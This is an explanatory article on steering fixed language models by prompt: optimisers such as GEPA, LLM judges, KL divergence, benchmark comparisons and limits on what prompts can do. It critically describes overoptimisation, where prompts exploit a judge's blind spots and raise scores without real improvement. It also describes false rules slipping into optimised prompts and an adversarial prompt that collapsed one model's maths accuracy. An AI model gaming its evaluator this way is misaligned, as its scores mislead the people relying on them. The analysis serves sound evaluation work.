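# Limits of steering language models by prompt: context cost, latent capability and overoptimised judges

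## Prompts, judges and the fixed model: the basic terms

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It produces answers, summaries or computer code by repeating this step, adding one piece at a time. A company that wants a model for a particular job, such as answering customers' questions, can train it further, which changes the network, or leave the network unchanged and work on the text that comes before each request, such as instructions, examples and notes on earlier mistakes. People used to write this text by hand. Programs now write a good deal of it by trying many versions, scoring the results and keeping the versions that score well. This costs much less than training, anyone can read the resulting text, and the scores often rise. The method also has limits, which are easy to miss while the scores are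 rising.

### What the model computes

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude models. At that rate, 10,000 tokens are 35,000 characters, or around 6,000 words.

The network uses its weights, often many billions of numbers set during training, to turn tokens into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, divide training into three stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights on enormous amounts of text so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Instruction tuning does the same with requests and good responses to them. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same request, in which usually a person has marked the better one, and makes responses like that one more probable.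 A fixed model is one whose weights stay the same after training.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the next step with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, so the output is nearly the same every time.

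Because of the random draw, one request can bring many different answers, and it makes sense to talk about a distribution over whole answers. Write x for the request, p for the prompt (here, the text in front of the request) and y for the answer, made of tokens y₁ to y_T. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) sets out the same decomposition for text in general:

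q(y | p, x) = q(y₁ | p, x) · q(y₂ | p, x, y₁) · … · q(y_T | p, x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.4 given the first, the two-token answer has probability 0.2. We write q for the network with all its weights, a function that stays the same from request to request. A prompt affects the output only by changing the input to that function.

### What goes into a prompt

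The prompt, request and answer must all fit in the context window, the largest amount of text the model can process at once. Some models also generate "thinking" tokens, which are rough working before the answer. According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, these count toward the limit too. Windows have become large, and in 2025 Anthropic offered one of 1 million tokens as a beta feature.

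Most products built on language models have a system prompt, which the developer writes and the software silently places before the user's input. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and covers topics ranging from the length of bullet points to refusing help with weapons. A prompt can also include demonstrations, which are sample requests with their answers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put between 10 and 100 demonstrations in GPT-3's context window, without updating any weights, and found that larger models benefited more from them. Jurafsky and Martin note that demonstrations can help even when their answers are wrong. Their main effect seems to be to show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take.

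An optimised prompt is a prompt that an automatic search has found and the developer reuses on every request. A prompt optimiser is the program that runs this search. It proposes a change to the prompt, runs the model on some tasks, scores the outputs and keeps the change if the score improves. A rollout is one run of the model on one task, including the scoring. The optimiser GEPA (Agrawal et al., 2025) has a language model diagnose failed rollouts in words before it rewrites the prompt.

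Searches like this work on hard prompts, which consist of ordinary tokens. A soft prompt consists of vectors, which are lists of numbers adjusted by training and fed into the network in place of tokens. Soft prompts require access to the model's internals. As Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* points out, they therefore can't be used with a model offered only through an API, an interface where the customer sends text and gets text back.

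### Three ways to change the answers

Suppose a software company has a support assistant that runs on a 10,000-token prompt produced by a prompt optimiser. The prompt contains the refund rules, a guide to tone and a few dozen worked examples. A customer's request and the assistant's answer are each 500 tokens long. While the optimiser searched for the prompt, a second language model graded the assistant's answers. The company would like the answers to improve further.

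The company can keep editing the prompt, which changes p but not q. Only a text file persists, and the company needs only permission to send text to the model.

The company can leave the model and prompt unchanged and choose among outputs. The usual method, best-of-n, draws n answers to the same request, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. The company keeps using the scorer and selection rule, and pays for n answers each time a customer writes in. Best-of-n can only return an answer the model has generated, so it helps when the model already produces good answers occasionally.

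The company can also fine-tune the model, which changes q. Fine-tuning is further training, either by imitation of good answers or by reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and the training raises the probability of those that score well. This produces new weights that need no extra text at run time. Anyone with a model's weights and the necessary hardware can fine-tune it. For models behind an API, access to fine-tuning depends on the provider and has been shrinking. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new organisations lost access to self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers lose the ability to start new training jobs on January 6, 2027. Models already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base model. Anthropic did not offer fine-tuning through its API when it wrote its glossary, but it invited interested customers to ask.

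| | Editing the prompt | Best-of-n | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the text in front of the request | which of n answers the customer gets | the weights |
| What persists | a text file | the scorer and the selection rule | a new set of weights |
| Access needed | sending text to the model | drawing several answers, and a scorer to rank them | the weights, or a provider's training service |
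| Extra work on each request | processing the prompt | generating and scoring n answers | no extra tokens |
| What a person can inspect | every word of the text | the candidates and their scores | numbers that are hard to interpret |

The comparison follows Wahi (2026), *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, which treats all three methods as ways of pushing a model's outputs toward a higher score. Wahi warns that a person who has read every word of a prompt may still be unable to predict its effect, because a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal while a long addition does almost nothing. Real systems also combine the methods. A system might sample several answers under an optimised prompt, use a judge to pick one, and perhaps later fine-tune the model on the answers the judge picked.

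### Measuring how far the answers have moved

Researchers need a common measure of how much any of these methods has changed the distribution over answers. The usual one is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) · ln( new(y) / old(y) )

The divergence is calculated over the answers that the changed system gives. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero.

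Suppose half of the support assistant's answers to a request mention the refund deadline, and the scorer gives 1 to answers that mention it and 0 to the rest. Best-of-4 returns an answer without the deadline only if all four drafts lack it, which has probability 1/16. The share of answers with the deadline therefore rises from 1/2 to 15/16, and the divergence is (15/16) · ln(1.875) + (1/16) · ln(0.125), or about 0.46 nats.

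Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this two-outcome case to correct a formula. Earlier papers had taken the divergence of best-of-n to be exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. The bound is still useful because it grows slowly with n, so even best-of-1,000 has a divergence of at most about 5.9 nats.

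In reinforcement learning, developers commonly limit the divergence by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward, because they expect a model that stays near its starting point to keep most of its other abilities. A company that steers a model by prompt can cap the prompt at 10,000 tokens, but as Wahi notes, this does not usefully limit the divergence.

### Judges, and the two rewards

A program can check a sum or a line of code, but not whether a reply to an annoyed customer was accurate, complete and polite. People are too slow and expensive to grade every rollout, so developers use a judge, a learned evaluator that scores outputs. Some judges are reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to output a single number. Others are ordinary language models prompted to give a grade.

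*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes direct assessment, in which the judge gives one answer an absolute score, from pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two. The developer can add a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). A typical prompt for pairwise scoring, used in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), tells the judge to compare the answers impartially on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other criteria, then rate each from 1 to 9. It also tells the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, perhaps because these had skewed earlier judgments.

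A language model used as a judge also samples its tokens at random, so it can give different verdicts on the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) therefore treats each verdict as one trial of a random process and defines a flip rate over repeated trials. A judge's choice between two answers can also disagree with the scores it gives them separately.

The proxy reward is what the search maximises, here the judge's grade. The true reward is what the grade should measure, here whether the customer got correct and usable help. The judge's errors do harm when they put a worse answer above a better one. Marking every answer one point too high would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same.

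Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so experiments use a stand-in. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one "gold" reward model as the true reward, optimised against weaker proxy models and tracked both scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, uses the same setup, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. This setup makes it easy to plot the two rewards against each other, but it assumes that the gold model's errors do not matter.

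### Which tasks the score comes from

A prompt can also score well because the search has fitted it to the particular tasks it was scored on. The standard precaution is to split the tasks into three sets. The optimiser works from rollouts on the training set, and the candidate prompt that scores best on the validation set is selected. The final score comes from the held-out set, which is not used in the search or the selection.

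In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) show how much the split can matter. They ran GEPA on the two system prompts of an agent that writes research reports with citations, and language-model judges supplied much of the reward. They used 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 held-out tasks, with no topic in more than one set. The two prompts together grew from 1,069 words to 3,611. The reward rose by 0.202 on the validation set (from 0.672 to 0.874) but by only 0.079 on the held-out set (from 0.702 to 0.781). Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing a winner on few tasks with a noisy judge, which favours candidates that scored well by luck.

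Wahi points out that a judge's blind spot will also raise the score on fresh, held-out tasks if the same judge scores them. Catching the blind spot requires a different evaluator.

### The support assistant and its limits

The support assistant's 10,000-token prompt goes in front of every request and makes up about 95% of the 10,500 tokens the model has to process before it can begin its answer. The prompt, request and answer fit easily in a million-token window, filling about 1% of it. But the model has to process the prompt for every customer, and the company has to weigh that repeated processing against whatever the prompt improves.

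The weights set another limit. If the company launched a product after the model's training ended, the model can answer questions about it only from facts in the prompt or the request. Skills are harder to supply this way. The assistant may fail to trace a fault through a long error log because the weights do not support that skill or because nothing in the prompt has brought it out, and the failure can look the same in both cases. A latent capability is one that the weights allow but ordinary prompts do not produce. Elicitation is the effort to bring it out by prompts, tools, repeated sampling or fine-tuning.

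Suppose the judge gives higher marks to replies that cite the refund policy by section number, whether or not the section applies. An optimiser that tries enough prompts is likely to find and keep an instruction to cite sections. Wahi describes a production system where something similar happened. A prompt change that adopted the judge's vocabulary raised the share of rationales that passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Overoptimisation means pushing the proxy reward past the point where the true reward stops rising or begins to fall.

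## How prompt optimisers search and how much they gain

The support assistant's 10,000-token prompt came out of an automatic search. In the notation used above, a prompt optimiser looks for the prompt p that gives the highest value of

E[ μ(y, m) ], where y is drawn from q(y | p, x)

and it may use at most B rollouts to find it. E stands for the average over the requests x that the company expects. μ is the scorer, and m is whatever the scorer needs besides the answer, such as a reference answer or a rubric. Trying every prompt is out of the question, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore describes an optimiser by the prompts it considers, the way it scores them and the rule by which it picks what to try next.

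### From swapped tokens to written criticism

Early prompt optimisers needed access to the network's internals. AutoPrompt (2020) calculated how a small change in each token of the prompt would affect the score, and swapped tokens accordingly. Like soft prompts, this method can't be used through an API. Most later optimisers send text to a model and work with the text it returns. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls these black-box methods.

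APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022) shows a language model some solved examples, asks it to write instructions that would produce them, then scores the instructions and keeps the best. An optional step tried variations of the best instructions, but Chen (2026) notes in *Simplicity Goes Far* that this stopped helping after a few rounds and that APE's developers left it off by default. OPRO (2023) also shows the model a history of earlier attempts. EvoPrompt (2023) has the model combine and mutate prompts, as in an evolutionary algorithm. MIPROv2 (2024) is meant for systems that chain several model calls, each with its own prompt. It searches over instructions and demonstrations together, using a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next combination to try.

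ProTeGi (2023) and TextGrad (2024) have a model criticise the answers in words and then edit the prompt to address the criticism. Both papers call the criticism a textual gradient, by analogy with ordinary training, where the gradient is a list of numbers showing which way to adjust each weight. The analogy is limited, which matters for explaining the gains.

### One round of GEPA on the support assistant

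GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) appeared in July 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026, and papers on newer optimisers routinely use it as the main baseline. It takes written feedback only from the training set and uses the validation set only for scores. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts that initially contains only the developer's own prompt.

Suppose the search for the support assistant's prompt now has three prompts in its pool. The judge has graded each from 0 to 10 on four validation requests (a real search would use dozens).

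| | Refund | Password reset | Copy of an invoice | Double charge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 9 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Prompt B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Prompt C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 7.0 |

A greedy optimiser would revise A, because A has the best average. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that got the best grade on at least one request. All three prompts qualify, C because it ties with A on the invoice. GEPA then drops any prompt that is dominated, meaning that another prompt does at least as well on every request and better on at least one. A dominates C, so C is dropped. The remaining prompts form the Pareto frontier, and GEPA draws one of them at random, weighted by the number of requests on which it has the best grade. It therefore picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. B has the lowest average of the three, but it is the only prompt that handles a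 double charge, and a search based only on averages would lose the instructions that make this possible.

Suppose GEPA draws B. It then runs the assistant on a minibatch, a small random batch of training requests, which here has three. It stores a full text trace of each run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The judge gives each reply a grade and a written reason. One customer wanted a refund on an annual plan, but the assistant quoted the 14-day deadline for monthly plans. The judge gives this reply 2 out of 10 and notes that the deadline belongs to a different plan. The other two replies get 6 and 7, so the average is 5.

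A language model, called the reflection model, then receives prompt B with the traces, grades and reasons, and writes a new version. It might add "Find out which plan the customer has before stating a refund deadline." GEPA runs the assistant on the same three requests with the new prompt. If the average doesn't rise, GEPA discards the new prompt, having used six rollouts. If the average rises, GEPA adds the new prompt to the pool and grades it on the whole validation set. With 50 validation requests, an accepted prompt uses 56 rollouts, which is why most of GEPA's rollouts go to validation. Three requests are a weak test, so some bad edits will pass by luck, and GEPA relies on the larger validation set to catch them. When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

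If a system contains several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn. An optional step called Merge combines the best version of one prompt with the best version of another from a separate line of revisions.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

*GEPA* compares the optimiser with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each task and changes the model's weights so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely. The comparison uses Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on six tasks. Two of them require several rounds of document search. In HotpotQA, the model answers questions by combining facts from more than one document, and in HoVer it checks whether a claim is true. IFBench tests precise instruction following, and PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without passing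 on private data. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math test mathematics.

| Qwen3 8B | Baseline | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 55.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 47.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 36.22 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 81.55 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 20.00 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 46.60 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
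| Average | 45.23 | 47.84 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task, while GEPA used an average of 3,936. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after 243 to 1,179 rollouts, depending on the task. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a company whose rollouts involve slow or expensive tools.

The six-point lead in the average comes almost entirely from the two document-search tasks. On the other four, GEPA is ahead by less than one point on average, and on AIME-2025 it trails by six points, which is less than two of the test's 30 problems. Scores on AIME-2025 also vary widely with the set-up. When Chen reran the unoptimised Qwen3 8B, it scored 47.33, which is 20 points above the baseline in *GEPA* and well above the score that GRPO reached there.

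The GRPO runs used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. LoRA could have limited GRPO's performance, though *GEPA* reports a similar result from a run with full fine-tuning. The rollout budget could also have limited it, since recent GRPO projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts.

GRPO may therefore have been well below its best score when it stopped at 24,000 rollouts. The table compares the methods on an 8-billion-parameter model with a limited budget, so it does not show that prompts beat training in general.

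Customers can't run GRPO on GPT-4.1 Mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, so the comparison on that model is only between prompt optimisers. The average score rose from 53.03 to 58.67 with MIPROv2, 59.14 with TextGrad and 65.22 with GEPA. Adding Merge to GEPA raised it to 66.36. On Qwen3 8B, Merge hurt performance and lowered the IFBench score to 28.23, below that of the unoptimised prompt.

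GEPA differs from GRPO in several ways, each of which could explain its lead. It learns from text, whereas GRPO gets one number per rollout. It has an elaborate rule for choosing what to revise. It also changes the instructions, which may produce behaviour that a modest weight update does not. Other experiments vary these factors one at a time.

### Wider reach

HotpotQA is the clearest example of how much a single prompt change can affect a model's behaviour. The unoptimised prompt for the second document search says only "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It doesn't explain that the second search should find documents the first one missed. GEPA's prompt explains this at length, tells the model not to paraphrase the original question, and gives an example: if the summary covers one small parish and the question asks about the wider region, search for the region.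 Adding one such paragraph changes the model's behaviour on every question. With GRPO, which gained one point on HotpotQA, the model has to happen to write a good query before training can make similar queries a little more likely.

Competition mathematics is different, because the model doesn't need a prompt to explain the task. GRPO raised the AIME-2025 score by almost 11 points and GEPA by less than 5. In *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026), GRPO likewise did better than prompt optimisation on some interactive games. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's Elo rating as a game player (a measure of strength computed from wins and losses), but the model still played far below the level of a comparison system. Its play also became repetitive. In 200 games against one opponent, the number of distinct games fell from 96 to 6.

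It seems that a prompt helps most when the model lacks a good description of the task, and that training helps most when the model needs practice at it. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of tasks and small models. A cleaner test would run GRPO with the prompt that GEPA found and train until the score stopped rising.

### Richer feedback

If GEPA's gains come from detailed criticism, wrong criticism should remove them. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wrong feedback on optimisers of the TextGrad type, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operators. Replacing the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones did not significantly reduce test accuracy on any of the three datasets, whereas in ordinary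 training a model that learns from wrong answers gets worse. The main comparisons used 30 runs per setting, which was probably enough to detect a large effect but may not have been enough to detect a small one.

Melcer and colleagues also ran the optimiser for ten passes over the same 30 questions. A network trained this way would start to memorise them. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first, and the optimiser failed to learn wrong answers even when they were presented consistently. They attribute this to the rewritten prompts containing mostly general advice, such as reasoning step by step, keeping the answer within the length limit, or using the right format. A model can work out such advice without knowing the answer to any particular question.

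One of their best prompts for the liar puzzles told the model that the puzzles always have definite answers and that it should never settle for "unknown", although some of the puzzles can't be solved. The false claim got into the prompt because a language model acting as critic had wrongly insisted on a definite answer. It raised the score because "unknown" is seldom correct and the model gives it too often. When the optimiser received accurate feedback, it usually wrote a milder and truer instruction, which the model tended to ignore. The support assistant could pick up a similar false rule. If nearly all refund requests in the training tasks are valid, "refund requests are always valid" will score well.

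Feedback can still help. On the liar puzzles, leaving the answers out altogether hurt when the optimiser adopted each new prompt without testing it. On two of the three datasets, feedback on actual outputs also worked better than simply asking for an improved prompt. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which keeps GEPA's search but chooses more carefully which feedback to show the reflection model, reports better prompts with half the rollouts. On one dialogue task, they beat ordinary GEPA's full-budget prompts by 7.69 points on familiar services and by 5.19 on new ones. In two further studies, the lead shrank as both methods got more rollouts. Good feedback seems to speed up the search more than it raises the score it can eventually reach.

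### Better search

*GEPA* compares rules for selecting which prompt to revise next, keeping the rest of the optimiser the same. With Qwen3 8B, the unoptimised prompts averaged 48.84 across four tasks. Always revising the best prompt so far raised the average to 54.89, and revising from the top four (beam search) raised it to 53.95. GEPA's own rule, which selects from the Pareto frontier, raised it to 61.28. The version that always revised the best prompt found one improvement, then used the rest of its budget without finding another.

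Chen's audit makes this look less decisive. His control draws a few random training examples, has a model write a prompt from them, scores the prompt on validation tasks, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. It never examines failures or revises earlier prompts. The control is essentially APE, used in place of GEPA. On HotpotQA its 1,020 rollouts amount to 20 prompts, each scored on 50 tasks.

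| GPT-4.1 Mini, rerun by Chen | Baseline | Plain search | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 59.00 | 65.00 |
| HoVer | 40.33 | 54.67 | 49.67 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 51.53 | 49.83 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 94.09 | 90.10 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 59.52 | 64.21 |
| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 |
| Average rollouts | – | 1,761 | 3,936 |

The averages tied, and the plain search cost $7.70 against GEPA's $11.34. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA was slightly ahead, by 62.46 to 62.05. Results differed between tasks. GEPA kept its lead on HotpotQA even when Chen gave the plain search 6,120 rollouts, although the gap on GPT-4.1 Mini narrowed to 1.33 points. On HoVer, the plain search did poorly with 620 rollouts and overtook GEPA only with a budget as large as GEPA's. These are single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

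The two experiments are compatible. The greedy version of GEPA gets stuck because every new prompt is a revision of the same old one, a problem Chen's search avoids by writing each prompt from scratch. Both suggest that variety among the candidates matters, and that random examples can supply much of it. Melcer and colleagues found something similar on the liar puzzles. Testing five new versions of the prompt at each step beat adopting each new version untested, but testing only one did not, so the benefit came from having more chances to find a good prompt.

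Chang and Chen also give up variety. Their Naive Prompt Optimization keeps a single line of revisions, in which a "teacher" model rewrites the current prompt using feedback from the rollouts. They report results comparable to or better than GEPA's with fewer rollouts, and the advantage grows as the teacher gets stronger. This probably explains why greedy revision failed in *GEPA*'s own test, which used Qwen3 8B. A large, varied pool protects the search from bad revisions, which a weak model writes more often than a strong one. Chang and Chen call their results preliminary, and they still need testing on more tasks, but optimisers with strong teachers are already in use. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) also keeps a single line, with Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the teacher. *RLPE* (2026) runs GEPA and TextGrad with GPT-5.6 Sol as the teacher. Another simple method, *PrefPO*, asks a model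 which of two outputs is better and revises the prompt accordingly. It matches or beats GEPA, MIPRO and TextGrad on six of nine reasoning tasks.

Reinforcement learning can also train the model that writes the prompts. When Chen removed this training from one such optimiser, StablePrompt, text classification scores changed by at most half a point. The trained writer scored 2.3 points higher than the fixed one on open-ended generation and 1.8 points higher on a broad test of knowledge.

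All these searches pick the prompt with the highest validation score. This favours lucky prompts, as Lumer and colleagues noted, and more searching makes the bias worse. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50% and each is tested on 15 tasks, the standard error of each score is √(0.25/15), or about 13 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average, though it is no better than the others. Chen's runs show gaps of this size. With 15 validation problems, the winning AIME prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 80.0 in validation and 48.0 on the test.

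On LiveBench-Math, extra rollouts raised the validation score and lowered the test score. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), a small beam search on reasoning tasks raised accuracy by 0.40 on the tasks used for selection (from 0.40 to 0.80) and by 0.30 on the test set (from 0.20 to 0.50).

### When optimisation adds little

To test whether larger models gain less, Zhou and colleagues ran EvoPrompt on Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. On SST-5, a task of sorting film reviews by sentiment, accuracy rose by 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 5.9% for the 72-billion one and 1.1% for DeepSeek V3 (a relative gain, from 56.0 to 56.6). They also tried three optimisers on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with four datasets. The optimised prompt scored lower than the original in 4 of the 24 combinations.

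The wording of the prompts suggests why. For sorting news stories, the original prompt asked for "the category of the text", and the optimised versions asked for the main topic of a "news article". Telling a small model that the text is news may help it, but a large model can recognise news without being told, and swapping "identify" for "determine" doesn't help it either.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, though, because GEPA gained more on GPT-4.1 Mini than on the weaker Qwen3 8B (12.19 points against 9.62). Zhou and colleagues used short tasks that one sentence can describe, and they did not test reasoning models. What the starting prompt leaves out seems to matter at least as much as model size. When a benchmark starts from a carefully written prompt, optimisers tend to finish within one or two points of each other, so *ESPO* (2026) starts Claude Sonnet 4.5 from deliberately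 bad prompts, such as "Refuse to answer" for PUPA. A large gain from there shows that the optimiser can repair a bad prompt, but a company whose staff have spent months on its support assistant's instructions would probably gain much less.

Even a sizeable gain can come largely from better formatting. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model from 85.2% to 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A hand-written prompt gained 2 points, which was not statistically significant. GEPA's prompt told the model to output only the final answer and to use exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had narrowly missed the expected form now matched it. Outputs also became about a third shorter, and the average response time fell from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds. The improvement is useful to anyone who needs answers in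 that form, but it isn't evidence that the model got better at mathematics.

An average can also hide tasks that got worse. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) proposes counting the tasks a revision fixes separately from those it breaks. A revision that fixes 8 tasks in 100 and breaks 6 gains 2 points overall, but users who used to get good answers on those 6 tasks will notice the change. Such breakage may be another reason good starting prompts improve so slowly, since they leave fewer tasks to fix and more to break.

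Using a strong model as the rewriter does not prevent overfitting. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent carries out tasks at the command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and to 195 after the second. Much of the added text was lessons from individual tasks, and the prompt from the first set showed negative transfer, meaning those lessons hurt performance on other tasks.

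Recent models are still sensitive to their prompts, at least in that a bad prompt can make them perform much worse. In one experiment, *GEPA* reverses the score to search for a prompt that makes GPT-5 Mini fail while keeping the task description intact. The resulting prompt added a few pieces of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the formatting instruction. Accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of the number.

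### Moving a prompt to another model

A prompt optimised for one model can still help after a switch to another. *GEPA* tested prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.00 points, about three quarters of the 12.19 points gained by running GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini directly, and more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad gained on that model.

Half of the transferred gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 27.67 points. PUPA rose by 11.48 and HoVer by 8.34, while the two mathematics tasks rose by only 3.34 and 1.11. This fits the idea that these prompts mainly describe the job. An explanation of what a second document search is for helps any model that can follow it, not just the one the optimiser used. Chang and Chen also report that their prompts help other models when copied word for word, especially models from the same family. After changing models,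 the support company could therefore start with its old prompt and run a new search only if held-out scores dropped.

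## What a prompt can make a fixed model compute

The optimised prompts that transferred well between models mainly described the task. What a description can achieve depends on the model's weights. Two theorems about this seem to conflict but are compatible, mostly because they assume different weights. One is that a single fixed model can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The other is that no prompt of any length can make a certain kind of model fit two short examples.

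### A model built to run programs

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks whose layers combine information from different tokens. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer of finite size can, with the right prompt, compute any function that a program could compute given enough time and memory. Each function needs only one prompt, which works for inputs of any length.

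In the proof, the prompt is a program in a simple language that uses two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current digit is 1 (or 0), or halt. Qiu and colleagues choose the weights so that the transformer executes any program given in the prompt. The transformer has to write out its working before it answers, because a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can't tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A program that takes t steps on a standard theoretical computer needs only on the order of t · log t written steps.

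The model behind the company's support assistant got its weights from training on text, not from someone choosing them to run programs. It may well follow a short procedure in its prompt, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do so for thousands of steps without mistakes. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited room for text, and "hardmax" attention, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens. The theorem does show that nothing in the general design of transformers rules out steering by prompt alone, but whether a particular model can be steered to a particular task depends on its weights.

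### Counting prompts

A limit on the prompt's length imposes a constraint that no choice of weights can remove. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Each token carries log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token prompt carries about 16,600 bits.

Suppose a model must answer 20,000 fixed yes/no questions, and decoding is deterministic, so the same prompt and question always give the same answer. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the questions. Each prompt produces one labelling, so all the 1,000-token prompts together produce at most about 2¹⁶⁶¹⁰, and most labellings cannot be produced by any prompt of that length. This limit also applies to the transformer in Qiu and colleagues' proof if its prompts are held to a fixed length, but the proof allows them to be as long as necessary.

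The limit is weaker if the model is allowed some mistakes. About 2³³⁷³ labellings differ from any given one on at most 500 questions. All the prompts together can therefore come within 500 mistakes of at most about 2¹⁹⁹⁸³ labellings, which is fewer than the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible. So for some labellings, the model gets more than 500 questions wrong even with the best 1,000-token prompt. But 500 mistakes in 20,000 is an accuracy of 97.5%, which many companies would be happy with.

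The counting argument also matters only when the answers follow no pattern. If refunds depend on the purchase date, and each request includes that date, one sentence stating the rule can cover 20,000 cases. But if staff decided 20,000 old warranty claims case by case, the prompt has to include each decision. The support assistant's 10,000 tokens can hold about 166,000 bits, so the argument doesn't rule out fitting in 20,000 decisions, though the model would still have to decode them correctly.

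### Hard prompts and soft prompts

Soft prompts can hold much more information than hard prompts. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, nearly four times as much as 1,000 tokens of text. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) shows that a transformer can use this capacity. In the smallest case, with one prompt token, one request token and one answer token, a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⱽ different mappings from requests to answers, but only V hard prompts. In a specially constructed transformer, a single trained vector in place of the prompt token can select any of these mappings.

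The difference between token and vector prompts also appears in a trained model. Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 distinct completions. When they instead used a single adjustable vector as the prompt, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token outputs without searching exhaustively.

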